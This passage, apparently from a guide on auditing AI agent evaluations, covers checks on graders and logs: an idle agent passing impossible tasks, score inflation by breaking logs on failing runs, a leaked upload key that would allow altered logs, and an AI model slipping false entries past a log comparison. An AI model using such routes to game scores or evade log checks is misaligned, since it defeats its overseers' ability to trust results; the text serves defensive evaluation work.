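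A single overall score can hide large differences. The chapter describes a program that looks for agents with excessive permissions. Its overall F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.654, but ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources. Flagging everything would have scored 0.601. The company should therefore report results for omissions, rewrites and additions separately, and compare them with those of a check that flags every log.

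### An agent that does nothing and a log that stops

On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer requests, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The agent that returned nothing scored 6% on the retail tasks. It passed the tasks that were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because the scorer checked only that the bookings were unchanged. This was the right outcome, but the agent had not looked up the ticket or the rules. The scorer for an impossible task should therefore also require an explanation of why the request can't be met.

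A score of zero could also mean that the scorer rejects everything, so the company should run the reference solutions through the same process and confirm that they pass. It should also submit work that makes the scorer crash. In MLE-Bench, an error during scoring produced a blank score, which later steps did not treat as a failure.

To test the logging, the company starts several runs and breaks the logging differently in each, for example by stopping the logging program, filling its disk or cutting its connection to storage. It should also try strange input. One record from Dai and colleagues contained 4.5 million null characters and crashed both of their log writers, so having a second writer was little help.

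Marking a run incomplete is acceptable only if the run still counts in the results. Wang and colleagues warn in their checklist against silently leaving out failed or crashed tasks. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, a score of 80%. If logging had broken in 20 of the 100 failed runs and the company left those out, the score would rise to 83.3%. An agent could then raise its score by breaking the log whenever it was about to fail a task.

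### How much a clean result proves

The comparison with the second writer raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records from runs with GPT-5.5. If its true false-alarm rate were p, the chance of seeing none in n records would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 84 records, p is about 3.5%. If all 500 of the company's logs were honest, that rate would produce 17 or 18 false alarms. A two-sided interval, which gives 3.6% for Mohammadi's 100 correct runs, would put the limit at 4.3%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because the 84 records came from only 14 tasks, each run twice on three harnesses. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 independent records without a false alarm.

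The same formula applies to missed alterations. A check that finds all 20 planted alterations could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones. To lower that limit to 5%, the check would have to find all of 59 planted alterations.

Sampling has a different weakness. Suppose somebody has altered 5 of the 500 logs and the company reads 50 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered log is

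1 − C(495, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 41%,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b logs from a. The reader may also fail to notice the alteration. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies in Dai and colleagues' study. The last column of the table uses that rate and assumes that each log gives the reader a separate chance.

| Logs read | Chance that at least one is altered | Chance that the reader flags an altered log |
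|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | 67% | 40% |
| 225 | 95% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 97% |

CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough to catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating. But reading all 500 records would raise about 25 false alarms, because the same model flagged 5% of unaltered records.

The company should therefore check the fingerprints of every log, which takes almost no effort and finds any change made after the anchor. A script can also compare every log with the second writer's account. Reading logs takes much more effort, so the company can limit it to the logs that these checks flag and a random sample of the rest.

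### A completed acceptance sheet

The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Outcome | Repeat after a change of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write attempts | Storage refused all 24 attempts from inside the container, but a key found there worked from outside | Failed, passed after repair | Storage, launcher or verifier software |
| Fingerprint comparison | No change to the logs, final files or scoring code after 500 gradings | Passed | Storage, launcher or verifier software |
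| Planted alterations | Fingerprints exposed all 60 simple edits; the second writer's account exposed all 60 with a recomputed chain; no alarms on 60 unaltered copies | Passed | Harness, agent's model or verifier's model |
| Idle agent | Passed 0 of 500 tasks; all 500 reference solutions passed | Passed | Harness, tasks or scoring code |
| Broken logging | Three runs stopped, and the harness marked the fourth incomplete | Passed | Harness or storage |

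The write-attempt test failed because the launcher had passed all its settings to the grader, including a key for uploading logs. The grader had no network connection, so it could not use the key itself. But a misled grader could have copied the key into the reasons for its verdict, and anyone who read them could then have uploaded an altered log of task 137 under the original name. A retention lock does not prevent such an upload.

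To repair this, the company changes the launcher to pass on only the read handle and the verdict channel. Because an earlier verdict may already contain the key, the company also cancels it and searches the stored verdicts for copies. It then repeats the write attempts and the fingerprint comparison. After a larger repair, it should repeat all five tests, since many of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had repaired were still open to new exploits.

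Changing the agent's model can make the log less complete even if the harness stays the same. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times with each of three models. They counted 4 misleading records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. Most of these records lacked tool calls that SWE-agent had refused. When the company changes the agent's model, it should therefore compare some unaltered logs with the second writer's account, as well as planting alterations.

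### Faults the tests cannot find

Planted alterations test only the kinds of tampering somebody thought to plant. An AI model got 35 false entries past Dai and colleagues' original comparison, and all of them repeated a genuine passage from the same log. The comparison checked only whether a passage had occurred at some point in the run. The company can look for such gaps by giving an outsider the full design and asking them to attack the whole process, from setting up the task to saving the verdict. It still learns only about the attacks the outsider tried.

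If the company controls every party, the tests also depend on its honesty. It could pass them on one system and run the real evaluation on another, or weaken the permissions after the tests.

An outside auditor can make this harder by choosing the planted alterations, keeping the list secret, and repeating the write attempts without notice during the real evaluation. The auditor should also fingerprint the software and settings that passed and compare them with those in use during the 500 runs. But if the auditor has to get those fingerprints from the company, the company can supply the expected values.
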